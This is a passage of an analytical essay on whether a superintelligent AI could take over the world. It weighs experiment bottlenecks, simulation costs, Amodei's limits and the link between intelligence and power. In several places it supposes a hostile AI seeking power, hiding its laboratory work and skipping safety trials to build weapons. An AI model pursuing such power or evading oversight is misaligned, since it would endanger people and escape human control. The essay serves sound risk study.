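An AI's rivals would face the same hard problems. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots could defeat humanity with imperfect methods as long as they were better than ours. Still, extra computing power gives less of an advantage when a problem is hard enough. If each city added to a route doubled the work of planning it, an AI with a thousand times its opponents' computing power could handle only about ten more cities. Complexity theory would therefore help sceptics if the tasks that matter in a takeover were hard in typical cases and had no good approximations. A commenter on Gwern's essay *Complexity no bar to AI* defends complexity as a decent guide to difficulty when it takes typical cases and approximations into account, and gives simulating quantum mechanics as an example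 of a hard problem.

### Simulating molecules

To design a drug or a weapon without laboratory work, an AI would have to predict how molecules behave. Physicists know the relevant law, Schrödinger's equation, but every electron repels every other, so nobody can solve it for one electron at a time. An exact description needs a number for each possible combination of electron positions. On a coarse grid of 10 × 10 × 10 points, describing one electron takes a thousand numbers and describing two takes a million. The ten electrons in a water molecule require $10^{30}$. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, as in table salt, have 28 electrons and require $10^{84}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

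Chemists therefore use approximations. *Density functional theory* works with the overall density of electrons instead of every combination of positions, and its cost typically grows with the cube of the number of electrons. A method called GW is more accurate for some properties, but its cost typically grows with the fourth power. Coupled-cluster theory, which chemists often treat as the gold standard for small molecules, grows with the seventh power in its usual form. The table shows what this growth does if each method takes one minute for 100 electrons. (In reality, the more accurate methods start out slower.)

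| How the work grows | Time for 1,000 electrons | Electrons handled in one minute with 1,000 times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Cube (density functional theory) | 17 hours | 1,000 |
| Fourth power (GW) | 7 days | about 560 |
| Seventh power (coupled cluster) | 19 years | about 270 |
| Doubling with each electron | about $10^{265}$ years | about 110 |

The methods that need less computation can be badly wrong. A material's *band gap* is a range of energies that its electrons can't have, which determines, for example, the colour of an LED. The simplest form of density functional theory often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. In a 2006 comparison by Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues, an advanced form of GW did much better but was still off by about 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide.

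Machine learning can make these calculations much faster. Researchers train models on the results of density functional theory and then use them on larger systems, although the models inherit the theory's errors. Machine learning can also improve the approximation. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that Skala, their learned version, met chemists' usual standard of accuracy for the energy needed to separate small molecules into atoms.

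A learned model can sometimes make simulating the physics unnecessary. Naam counted some important cases of protein folding among the exponentially hard problems. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods can measure them. It learned from known structures and from related proteins in other species, without simulating the atoms as they fold. Natural proteins are far from the worst case, because evolution has favoured ones that fold reliably. But knowing a protein's shape doesn't establish that a machine built from new proteins would work.

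Better methods may reduce the amount of computation needed. The growth rates in the table are for particular methods, and nobody has proved that these rates are the best possible for the molecules people care about. Quantum computers might also make some of these calculations much faster. But even a perfect calculation needs facts about the particular object. To predict the band gap of a lump of silicon, someone has to measure its temperature and find out what impurities it contains. Researchers often use fast simulations to discard most of the candidate materials, then make and test the few that remain.

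In Yudkowsky's scenario of proteins ordered by email, a short list of promising designs is much less useful than one design that is certain to work. If a plan has ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of working first time, the whole plan has about a 35 per cent chance of doing so. An AI that tested and corrected its designs could do far better, but the tests would take time and people might notice them. An AI that developed medicines for a drug company could run its tests openly, and the company would pay for them.

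## How far do missing data and slow experiments hold back a smarter mind?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligence could design new living things after very little testing. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the hard part of building custom biology is understanding the language of DNA, not making the tools. Their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would work it out in less than a week. They describe trees as self-copying factories that turn air into wood, and conclude that a mind that understood biochemistry well enough could build such factories for its own purposes.

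The journalist Timothy B. Lee replies in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* that living things are too complex for anyone to understand fully, however clever. At some point a designer has to test predictions in the real world, which is slow and error-prone. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves argue that AI systems are hard to predict because engineers grow them instead of crafting them. They compare this to evolution, which gave peacocks long tails that make it harder to escape predators. They write that if evolution ran again from a similar start, the result would be wildly different, and no amount of cleverness would let anyone predict the details. Lee agrees, and sees an obvious tension with the idea that an AI could quickly invent new forms of life.

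A partial answer to Lee is that predicting what evolution will produce means following one particular history, whereas a designer can choose among many designs and prefer the ones that behave predictably. But the designer has to know which designs are predictable, and people have mostly learned that by testing. Farmers improved wheat for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, by planting seeds and keeping the best plants. An AI could also combine a partial understanding with a lot of tests, so Lee's point wouldn't stop it from eventually designing organisms, though it does make designing them in a week look very optimistic.

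### Three frames of a falling apple

How much testing an AI needs depends partly on how much it can infer from the data people already have. Yudkowsky has long thought it could infer a great deal. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars start to brighten or dim, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. After about a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, one for each star that brightened or dimmed, and work out that they form a picture. A second picture arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that.

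Physicists work out from the first two pictures that they are looking at a world with five dimensions, and they draft equations for how its objects move. They have to make a major correction after the third picture. By the fifth, the pictures look almost exactly as people expect. The senders turn out to be slow-witted aliens, and humans eventually trick one of them into mixing the contents of some vials, which build tiny machines. All this takes three of the aliens' days, or half a billion years for the humans.

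Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

Such inferences have a theoretical limit because one bit of data can't, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how probable they are. At best, then, twenty bits are enough to pick one possibility out of $2^{20}$, or about a million. A webcam picture contains millions of bits, so the limit is far above anything people achieve by looking at one. However, Yudkowsky notes that repeated data add nothing, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity completely unrelated to it.

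titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist, wrote a long reply in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). A webcam video of two apples falling side by side shows them speeding up downwards at the same rate, and neither moving towards the other. To a viewer who has never heard of the Earth, this looks like evidence that masses *don't* attract each other. They do, but two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of a slip in the arithmetic, but a webcam couldn't detect either.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder.

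More video of the falling apple wouldn't help much, because after twenty frames the viewer has already worked out that it is accelerating steadily. To measure the attraction between two objects, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts. titotal also asks readers to study a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, so anyone who deduced relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they show.

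titotal was attacking a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. titotal takes the passage to mean that the AI would think relativity fairly likely, while Yudkowsky wrote only that it would be a hypothesis under consideration. It takes less data to think of a theory than to confirm it. For example, titotal suggests that the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, as a rival explanation for why the apples fall. This is close to the idea from which Einstein began, that someone in a small closed room couldn't tell gravity from acceleration. A brilliant viewer might get that far in three frames. But it would have no way to tell which of its theories was true, and it would need a true one to build anything that worked.

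As titotal accepts, no real AI would have so little data. It would start with most of what people have ever published, and some discoveries may already be hidden in that material.

### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, thinks hundreds of discoveries are waiting for someone who can connect known facts. His example in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. In particle physics, by contrast, he sees plenty of ingenious theories but too little data from particle accelerators to choose between them. He doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better there, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

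In his essay, Amodei describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He lists five things that would limit it. Cells, animals, machines and people respond at their own speed. Some of the necessary data don't exist. Some systems are chaotic or too complex to predict. Laws and habits, such as the rules for clinical trials, restrict what people will allow. Physics imposes absolute limits, such as the minimum energy a computer needs to erase a bit.

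Even so, he guesses that biology could advance at least ten times as fast, making 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He is very sceptical that it could make 100 years of progress in one, because researchers have to repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn what nobody can deduce.

He bases his estimate on the view that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that the discoveries depend more on skill than on long searches. This inference is reasonable but not decisive, since early success also brings researchers better laboratories and more money. Some of CRISPR's 25 years may also have gone to experiments that had to come first.

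Others think Amodei's limits are too strict. In the online discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader asks how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. Amodei partly agrees, as he expects AI to get around many of them in the long run, for instance by inventing laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals.

In another discussion, *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* (2026), one commenter goes further and argues that our best model of the laws of physics fits on a postcard, so experiments beyond those that establish the laws mainly save computation. Others reply that someone who knew the laws perfectly would still have to find out what a dog is. We can't infer from this how many such facts a superintelligence would have to collect.

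The same discussion quotes an interview Amodei gave to Ross Douthat in February 2026. He said chess and Go leave enormous room for greater intelligence, but the real world "has a lot of limiters". He doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at some problems in biology than 100 million geniuses. But he said an AI that didn't have to care about people might go to Mars and build its own automated factories. The maximum speed he had in mind applies to an AI that improves human society humanely.

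This matters for takeover arguments because a hostile AI could ignore one of the five limits whenever it could get away with it. For example, it could develop a weapon without the clinical trials a company must run to prove that a medicine is safe before selling it. The other four limits would still apply. Cells would grow no faster for a hostile AI than for anyone else, and it might have fewer laboratories if it had to hide its work.

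Amodei still expects biology to speed up greatly, but he has been less consistent about when. In 2024 he thought that AI powerful enough to start the five-to-ten-year speed-up might arrive as early as 2026. At an Anthropic event on 30 June 2026, he said that he didn't expect the speed-up within two years but that it might come in a decade, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic-language report *Claude for Scientific Research* (2026). In a July interview mentioned in IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* (2026), he said that AI wasn't yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year. He blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it and the infrastructure around research.

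By November Amodei sounded more confident. Stjepan Kalinic reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* (2026) that Amodei, who was selling shares at the time, told potential investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in less than a decade". Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, thought this unlikely and said that randomised trials in people were the slowest part. Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals said his company had tested about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug on its own, though his evidence covers only AI tools that already exist. Anthropic has also bought several biotech startups and reportedly opened its own laboratory, which suggests that it doesn't expect reasoning alone to be enough for biology.

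### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a project consists of thinking and experiments, one after the other. Let $s$ be the share of the time spent thinking, and let an AI think $k$ times as fast. The thinking then takes $s/k$ of the original time, while the experiments still take $1-s$. The whole project speeds up by

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If thinking takes 30 per cent of a project's time, an AI that thinks ten times as fast finishes the project 1.37 times as fast. The gains diminish from there. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast finishes it 1.42 times as fast, and even one that thinks instantly finishes it only 1.43 times as fast. These figures come from Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

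But a smarter planner might also need fewer experiments, or run them faster. If the time spent on experiments falls by a factor of $m$, the $1-s$ in the formula becomes $(1-s)/m$. The table shows the results for the same project.

| Speed of thinking | Experiments take as long as before | Experiments take half as long | Experiments take a tenth as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 1 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
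| 10 times faster | 1.4 | 2.6 | 10 |
| Instant | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14 |

The ceiling of 1.43 therefore holds only if the experiments take a fixed amount of time, and the real disagreement between the two sides is over whether they do. Amodei's tenfold speed-up would be impossible in this project if only the thinking got faster, but possible if the experiments also took a tenth as long. To finish a ten-year project of this kind in a week, an AI that thought instantly would still have to run seven years of experiments in that week, about 365 times as fast as before.

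Thinking may also take more than 30 per cent of the time in many projects, if it includes all desk work. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes laboratories using AI agents for the analysis, labelling and coordination that can make research take years. If such work took 80 per cent of a project's time, doing it instantly would make the project five times as fast, even if the experiments took just as long.

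### Can cleverness replace experiments?

Suppose one of 1,024 flasks is contaminated, and a test that can detect even a drop of the contaminated liquid takes a week. Testing the flasks one at a time could take almost twenty years. A cleverer researcher mixes drops from half the flasks and tests the mixture, which halves the number of flasks that could be contaminated. By repeating this every week with the remaining flasks, she finds the contaminated one in ten weeks.

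A still cleverer researcher needs only one week. He numbers the flasks in binary, giving each a ten-digit number made of 0s and 1s. He then prepares ten mixtures. The first contains a drop from every flask whose first digit is 1, the second a drop from every flask whose second digit is 1, and so on. He tests all ten at once and writes down, in order, a 1 for each positive test and a 0 for each negative one. The result is the contaminated flask's number.

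Better planning has cut the time needed from twenty years to a week, even though the test itself is no faster. Planning can't produce an answer in less than a week, because nothing distinguishes the flasks until the first results arrive. Going faster would require inventing a quicker test.

Real research is messier because the right answer may not be among the possibilities anyone has listed. A surprising result means another round of experiments, and the project takes at least the number of rounds multiplied by the length of each. If a study in mice takes three months and a project needs eight in a row, the project takes two years, even with a million copies of the AI working on it. If better planning reduces the eight studies to two, the project takes six months. Lee grants that smarter people come up with better experiments, but notes that the results still regularly surprise even the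 smartest people. For Yudkowsky and Soares's guess to be right, nearly all of those surprises would have to disappear.

Clinical trials are another case where better ideas could save time. OpenAI reports that they take nearly seven and a half years on average, so an AI that invented a drug in a second might still wait years to learn whether it worked. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. A drug with twice the effect needs roughly a quarter of the patients. The mRNA vaccines against Covid worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months, though Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. But a large effect doesn't remove the wait if the disease develops slowly. To learn whether a drug prevents dementia twenty years later, researchers have to wait twenty years or find an earlier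 sign that reliably predicts it.

AI has already replaced some experiments. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* recounts how, in July 2021, DeepMind released AlphaFold's predicted structures for every protein in the human body. Researchers had taken about 50 years to work out half of them by hand, and a doctoral student could spend years on a handful. AlphaFold made a huge number of experiments unnecessary by learning from the results of earlier ones, which is possible only where people have already collected enough of the right data.

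### What happened when people used AI

Few studies have tested how much AI helps with physical experiments. The largest trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether it helps beginners. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet.

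Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help more with the easier work. At keeping human cells alive, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62.

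So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. When planning it, Hong and colleagues had assumed that 40.4 per cent of the AI group and 18.8 per cent of the others would complete them. With the low success rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also suggests what held people back. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, which newer models may do less often. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn how to handle cells by watching someone do it. An AI that directed skilled technicians or laboratory robots wouldn't need to teach anyone how to handle cells. The trial is therefore better evidence about how hard it is to turn advice into manual skill than about how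 many experiments a superintelligence would need. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

Software developers can often test their work in seconds, but they face bottlenecks too. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) covers a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match.

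If that gap means developers wrote code 2.8 times as fast but finished products only 1.3 times as fast, the formula implies that writing code was about 36 per cent of the work. Even instant coding would then make releases only about 1.6 times as fast. This is just an illustration, because the 2.8 comes from the largest increase, 180 per cent, and more activity isn't the same as faster work. The rest of the work might include deciding what to build and checking that it is safe to release. An AI could eventually do much of that too, but it would have more trouble raising total downloads, because users have limited time to try new software.

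In September 2026, Anthropic said that its AI model, Claude, had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen then said that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). If the group is right, the discovery came at least partly from interpreting data that people had spent years collecting. That would still be useful, and it is the kind of work that Amodei expects AI to speed up. But we would learn little from it about how quickly an AI could have made the discovery without that research.

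Mathematicians don't need laboratories to prove theorems, and AI has improved at mathematics extremely quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems published by the research group Epoch AI. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of them in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent. Epoch corrected many of the problems between those dates, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but the corrections can't plausibly explain most of the rise.

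In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Where people have to check the work themselves, checking limits how much AI can speed up mathematics. If checking had taken 5 per cent of the time, even an AI that proved theorems instantly would make the whole process only twenty times as fast.

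The contrast between mathematics and biology could arise because experiments are the main bottleneck, but it could also come from how AI is trained. Because a computer can check many mathematical answers instantly, developers can train an AI on huge numbers of problems and reliably reward it for being right. AI may therefore simply have become better at mathematics than at biology. If so, progress in biology could speed up a lot as AI improves, even if each experiment takes as long as it does now. AlphaFold's success in predicting protein structures also doesn't fit a simple division between the two fields, because biology is a laboratory science.

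A more direct test would be to give human and AI planners the same biological question and laboratory, then count the rounds of experiments each needs to answer it. If Lee is right, the AI's count should level off well above one, however intelligent the AI becomes. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the count should keep falling until the AI's designs usually work the first time.

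## If intelligence brings power, why do the smartest people rarely rule?

Chaos, hard computations and slow experiments would hold back any mind. Sceptics also argue that if intelligence brought power, the most intelligent people would hold most of it, and they don't. Grace notes that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98 per cent of the population, apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are smarter than the public on average, but not radically so, and Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs, isn't a major force in the world.

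In Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee gives examples from the Second World War. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped the United States build the atomic bomb, and the mathematician Alan Turing helped Britain read coded Nazi messages. None of them gained much political power, but their work made Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and Harry Truman more powerful, because only a government could enrich the uranium and intercept the messages. Lee argues that an AI trying to take over the world would also start with far fewer resources than the governments and companies opposing it.

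These scientists weren't trying to overthrow anyone, so their careers don't show what would have happened if they had tried. But Szilard did want a say in how the bomb was used. In July 1945 he organised a petition asking Truman not to drop it unless surrender terms had been announced in detail and Japan had refused them. Truman's government dropped two bombs the following month.

### How clever are politicians?

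Sweden has unusually good data on this because its army tested nearly every young man for decades. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) matched the results for men born between 1951 and 1980 to records of everyone who had run for national or municipal office since 1982. Most of the men took the test at 18, before going to university. It covered problem solving and several kinds of reasoning, and the army scored it from 1 to 9, with 5 as the average. Each point equals half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread. A score one standard deviation above average is written +1. About 84 per cent of people score below +1, and about 98 per cent score below +2.

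Psychologists then interviewed the men who had scored 5 or more. They gave each a leadership score, also from 1 to 9, based on traits such as emotional stability, perseverance and taking responsibility.

The table shows the averages for several occupations in 2011. Barak and Edelman converted them into standard deviations in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, where they use the figures in an argument about long-term planning.

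| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | +0.4 | 6.1 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | +0.6 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | +0.7 | 6.6 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | +0.85 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | +0.9 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | +1.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | +1.2 | 6.5 |

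The men who run Sweden are clearly smarter than average, but less so than its doctors. The heads of large firms scored lower than doctors on the cognitive test but earned three times as much. Academic economists scored higher than members of parliament on that test but much lower on leadership.

When Dal Bó and colleagues pooled the elections from 1991 to 2010, they got a higher average for members of parliament, about +0.84. Scores also rose with rank. Unsuccessful candidates for municipal councils averaged 5.6, elected councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. Family privilege doesn't explain most of this, because elected politicians' lead over their own brothers was 70 per cent as large as their lead over the population.

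*Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* (Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues, 2022) found that local politicians in Finland outscored the population by practically the same margin as those in Sweden. Finnish voters choose individual candidates, while in Sweden the parties largely decide who gets their seats.

### Eight times as likely, and still very rare

The average of +0.7 measures how intelligent politicians are. To learn about returns to intelligence, we need to know how much a person's chance of becoming a politician rises with intelligence. That chance can rise a lot even when the average is only +0.7, so the average doesn't show that high intelligence is of little use in politics.

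An invented rule illustrates this. Let $x$ be a person's ability in standard deviations from the average, and assume that ability follows the usual bell curve. Let the chance of entering parliament be proportional to $e^{bx}$, so that it rises exponentially with ability. To find how ability is distributed inside parliament, multiply the bell curve by this chance:

$$e^{bx} \cdot e^{-x^2/2} = e^{b^2/2} \cdot e^{-(x-b)^2/2}$$

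The result is the same bell curve, moved to the right by $b$. An average of +0.7 in parliament therefore means $b$ is 0.7. A person at +3 is then about eight times ($e^{0.7 \times 3} = e^{2.1}$) as likely to get in as an average person.

Yet only about one person in 740 scores above +3. In a parliament the size of Sweden's, with 349 members, about four would score that high and about 84 would be below average. Sweden has about seven million adults, so even a person at +3 would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of holding a seat. The smartest people would rarely rule, even though being smarter would improve a person's chances at every level.

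The result depends a lot on the average. If it is +0.84, the same rule makes a person at +3 about twelve times as likely as an average person to enter parliament. If it is +1.2, as it is for doctors, a person at +3 is about 37 times as likely as an average person to become a doctor.

The average doesn't show that the returns are high either. If a parliament excluded the bottom 44 per cent of the population and drew its members at random from everyone else, their average would also be +0.7, but a person at +3 would have no better chance of getting in than an average person. No real parliament works like that, but the chance could easily rise with ability for a while and then level off. The Swedish test is a poor guide to what happens at the very top, because the army gave the same score of 9 to everyone above +1.75, or about one man in 25.

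### Does extra ability stop paying?

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) looked for such a levelling-off in pay among 59,000 Swedish men who had taken the army test. Better-paid men scored higher on average, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average ability stayed at around one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. The University of Amsterdam (2023) gave luck and social background as likely reasons. Linköping University (2023) added that differences in prestige between jobs such as accountant, doctor, judge and member of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability.

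This doesn't necessarily mean that extra intelligence stops raising income. Imagine a country where pay rises steadily with ability, but one person in a hundred, chosen at random, also wins a lottery prize bigger than any salary. The top 1 per cent of earners would all be lottery winners, whose average ability would match the country's. They would therefore be less intelligent on average than the people just below them, even though everyone would still have earned more by being smarter.

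The Swedish result also does not appear in neighbouring countries. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, a preliminary draft, used similar army records from Finland and found no levelling-off. Average ability rose faster near the top of the pay scale. Among the top 1 per cent of earners, 29 per cent had the highest possible cognitive score, which the army meant to give to only 4 per cent of men, though it had become more common as scores rose. Terviö also looked at how pay varied with ability and found that it rose across the whole range, a little faster near the top. He called the difference from Sweden a mystery.

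Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes a later paper by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö, who found much the same pattern in Norway as in Finland. Some men with high scores earned very little, but almost no top earners had the lowest scores. So high ability seems closer to a requirement for the best-paid jobs than a guarantee of getting one. Still, these studies cover only men in three similar countries, and a large salary isn't the same as power.

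Intelligence may also matter much more for discovering things than for commanding people. Terviö cites research by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who found that about 7 per cent of Finnish men with the top score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with under 1 per cent of those below the median. An inventor's employer often owns the patent, much as the Allied governments controlled what their scientists made.

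Grace suspects that intelligence is less useful for strategy than people assume. It seems to her that clever people get rich and famous more often by displaying their cleverness, as writers and comedians do, than by using it to make decisions about the world, as engineers do. She admits that this may only reflect which jobs offer huge rewards to a few winners. A comedian can sell the same joke to millions, but an engineer is paid only once for improving a bridge.

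### Wanting power and getting help

Perhaps many of the cleverest people don't want to rule. If a mathematician stays out of politics because she prefers proving theorems, we can't infer how far her intelligence would have taken her there. Jokela and colleagues found that wanting to lead, being dutiful and striving for achievement predicted who entered Finnish politics better than any of the cognitive scores did. If people at +3 were only a quarter as likely as average people to seek office, the eightfold advantage in the illustration would be 32-fold among those who did seek it.

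Comparing successful candidates with unsuccessful ones removes part of this problem, since all of them stood for office. In Sweden, the successful candidates outscored the others by only 0.4 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Finnish voters also favoured the brighter candidates. So intelligence seems to help people who are already trying to get elected, but only modestly. The comparison is imperfect because some candidates probably let a party put them on its list without much wanting to win, and it leaves out the mathematician, who never stood.

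If lack of ambition is the main explanation, the human data understate what an ambitious AI could do. Takeover arguments usually assume that an AI would seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Grace doubts this. She would like some good romance, for example, but taking over the universe would be a very inefficient way to get it. Taking over might take an AI less effort, but that depends on how easily intelligence can be turned into power, so assuming that an AI would seek power can't settle the question.

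Rulers also need other people to obey them. A president depends on voters, officials and soldiers, and cleverness is only one way to win them over. Grace also lists money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness. An AI without these other advantages could be brilliant and still have little control.

This protects people only while they withhold those advantages. The wartime leaders also had a kind of security that leaders relying on AI might lack. They needed physicists, but they had many, with different loyalties and opinions, and could replace any one who caused trouble. A government that relied on copies of one AI for all its physics would find it harder to replace them or play them off against each other.

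### Are people too alike to compare?

People who fear AI often reply that humans are all so similar in intelligence that comparing them tells us little. Grace counters that the human range is wide in chess, at least. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, and by the Elo formula, a player with that lead would expect to drop about one point in 100,000 games. The gap between amateur play and random moves is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, according to guesses on a chess forum. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't reach the world champion's level until 1997.

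Lee thinks chess is misleading for a different reason. Both players start with equal pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. Outside chess, some people start with an army or a fortune. If the world champion began without a queen and both rooks, a decent club player would probably win. A stronger player can overcome a bigger handicap, but nobody knows how much extra intelligence would make up for lacking money or an army.

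The test scores don't settle this either, because standard deviations measure how unusual a person is, not how much more that person can do. If everyone's height were within a centimetre of the average, someone would still be three standard deviations above it. Psychologists designed the Swedish test to rank eighteen-year-olds, so we can't use the ranking to work out how far a machine lies above the cleverest of them, or what it could do with the difference.

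### Elephants, chimpanzees and culture

Introductions to AI risk often compare species instead of people. The argument is that humans dominate other animals because we are more intelligent, so something more intelligent than us would dominate us. Grace objects that elephants are far cleverer than gnats but don't rule them, and don't obviously have more control over their environment. She thinks humans are powerful largely because they share their discoveries and accumulate them over generations.

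Grace imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, along with furniture and electronics. The intelligence behind Bob's advantages was mostly other people's, including that of everyone who lived between Alice's time and his. He also benefits from banks, the internet and other means of coordinating with strangers. Grace adds that even in Bob's society, geniuses live much like everyone else.

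Barak and Edelman make a similar argument about scientists. Newton didn't need to be smarter than Archimedes to achieve more, because he was born later, with more knowledge to build on. They estimate that the scientific revolution led to a 10,000-fold increase in economic output, though people's brains were no bigger than those of hunter-gatherers. They think humans' ability to pass on knowledge arguably matters more than the difference in intelligence between one human and one chimpanzee.

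But passing on knowledge takes intelligence too. A chimpanzee raised in a library won't learn physics. Small differences in this ability could also have enormous effects, as a made-up example shows. Each generation of a tribe discovers ten useful things and passes on a share $r$ of everything it knows. Its knowledge eventually settles at

$$K = \frac{10}{1-r}$$

Raising $r$ from 90 to 99 per cent increases the number of things the tribe ends up knowing from 100 to 1,000, even though its members have become only slightly better at learning and no better at discovering anything. If nothing were ever lost, the tribe's knowledge would grow without limit.

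So culture explains why Alice was poor, but it doesn't show that intelligence has low returns. A species that learns slightly better can gain a great deal over thousands of years, even if one clever person gains little in a lifetime. AI may not make another leap of this size, because it already learns from human writing and so can't repeat the step from almost no shared knowledge to a lot. Barak and Edelman think AI may give human society new abilities without ever becoming its leader.

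### AIs that start with what humanity knows

Unlike Alice, an AI can start by learning from more writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. Some knowledge isn't written down, such as the habits people pick up from colleagues or the know-how engineers have built into a factory's machines. Grace thinks AIs could probably learn this too if people gave them the same opportunities as humans. Her best guess is that AIs will easily beat humans at absorbing information and at coordinating. If she is right, the culture argument would imply that AIs are even better placed to compete with people than a comparison of individual intelligence suggests.

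The argument does weaken the fear of a single AI that is only somewhat smarter than a person. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. Grace argues that expecting one slightly superhuman mind to build better weapons than such a project is wrong by a factor of about 100,000. In her view, an AI twice as smart as any human could buy a larger share of the technology everyone else uses, but its technology wouldn't be twice as good.

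She makes an exception for tasks that depend on the single best person. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and no individual can solve a 10, all of humanity working together can't either. The first AI to solve a 10 has overtaken the whole species by being only slightly better than the best mathematicians.

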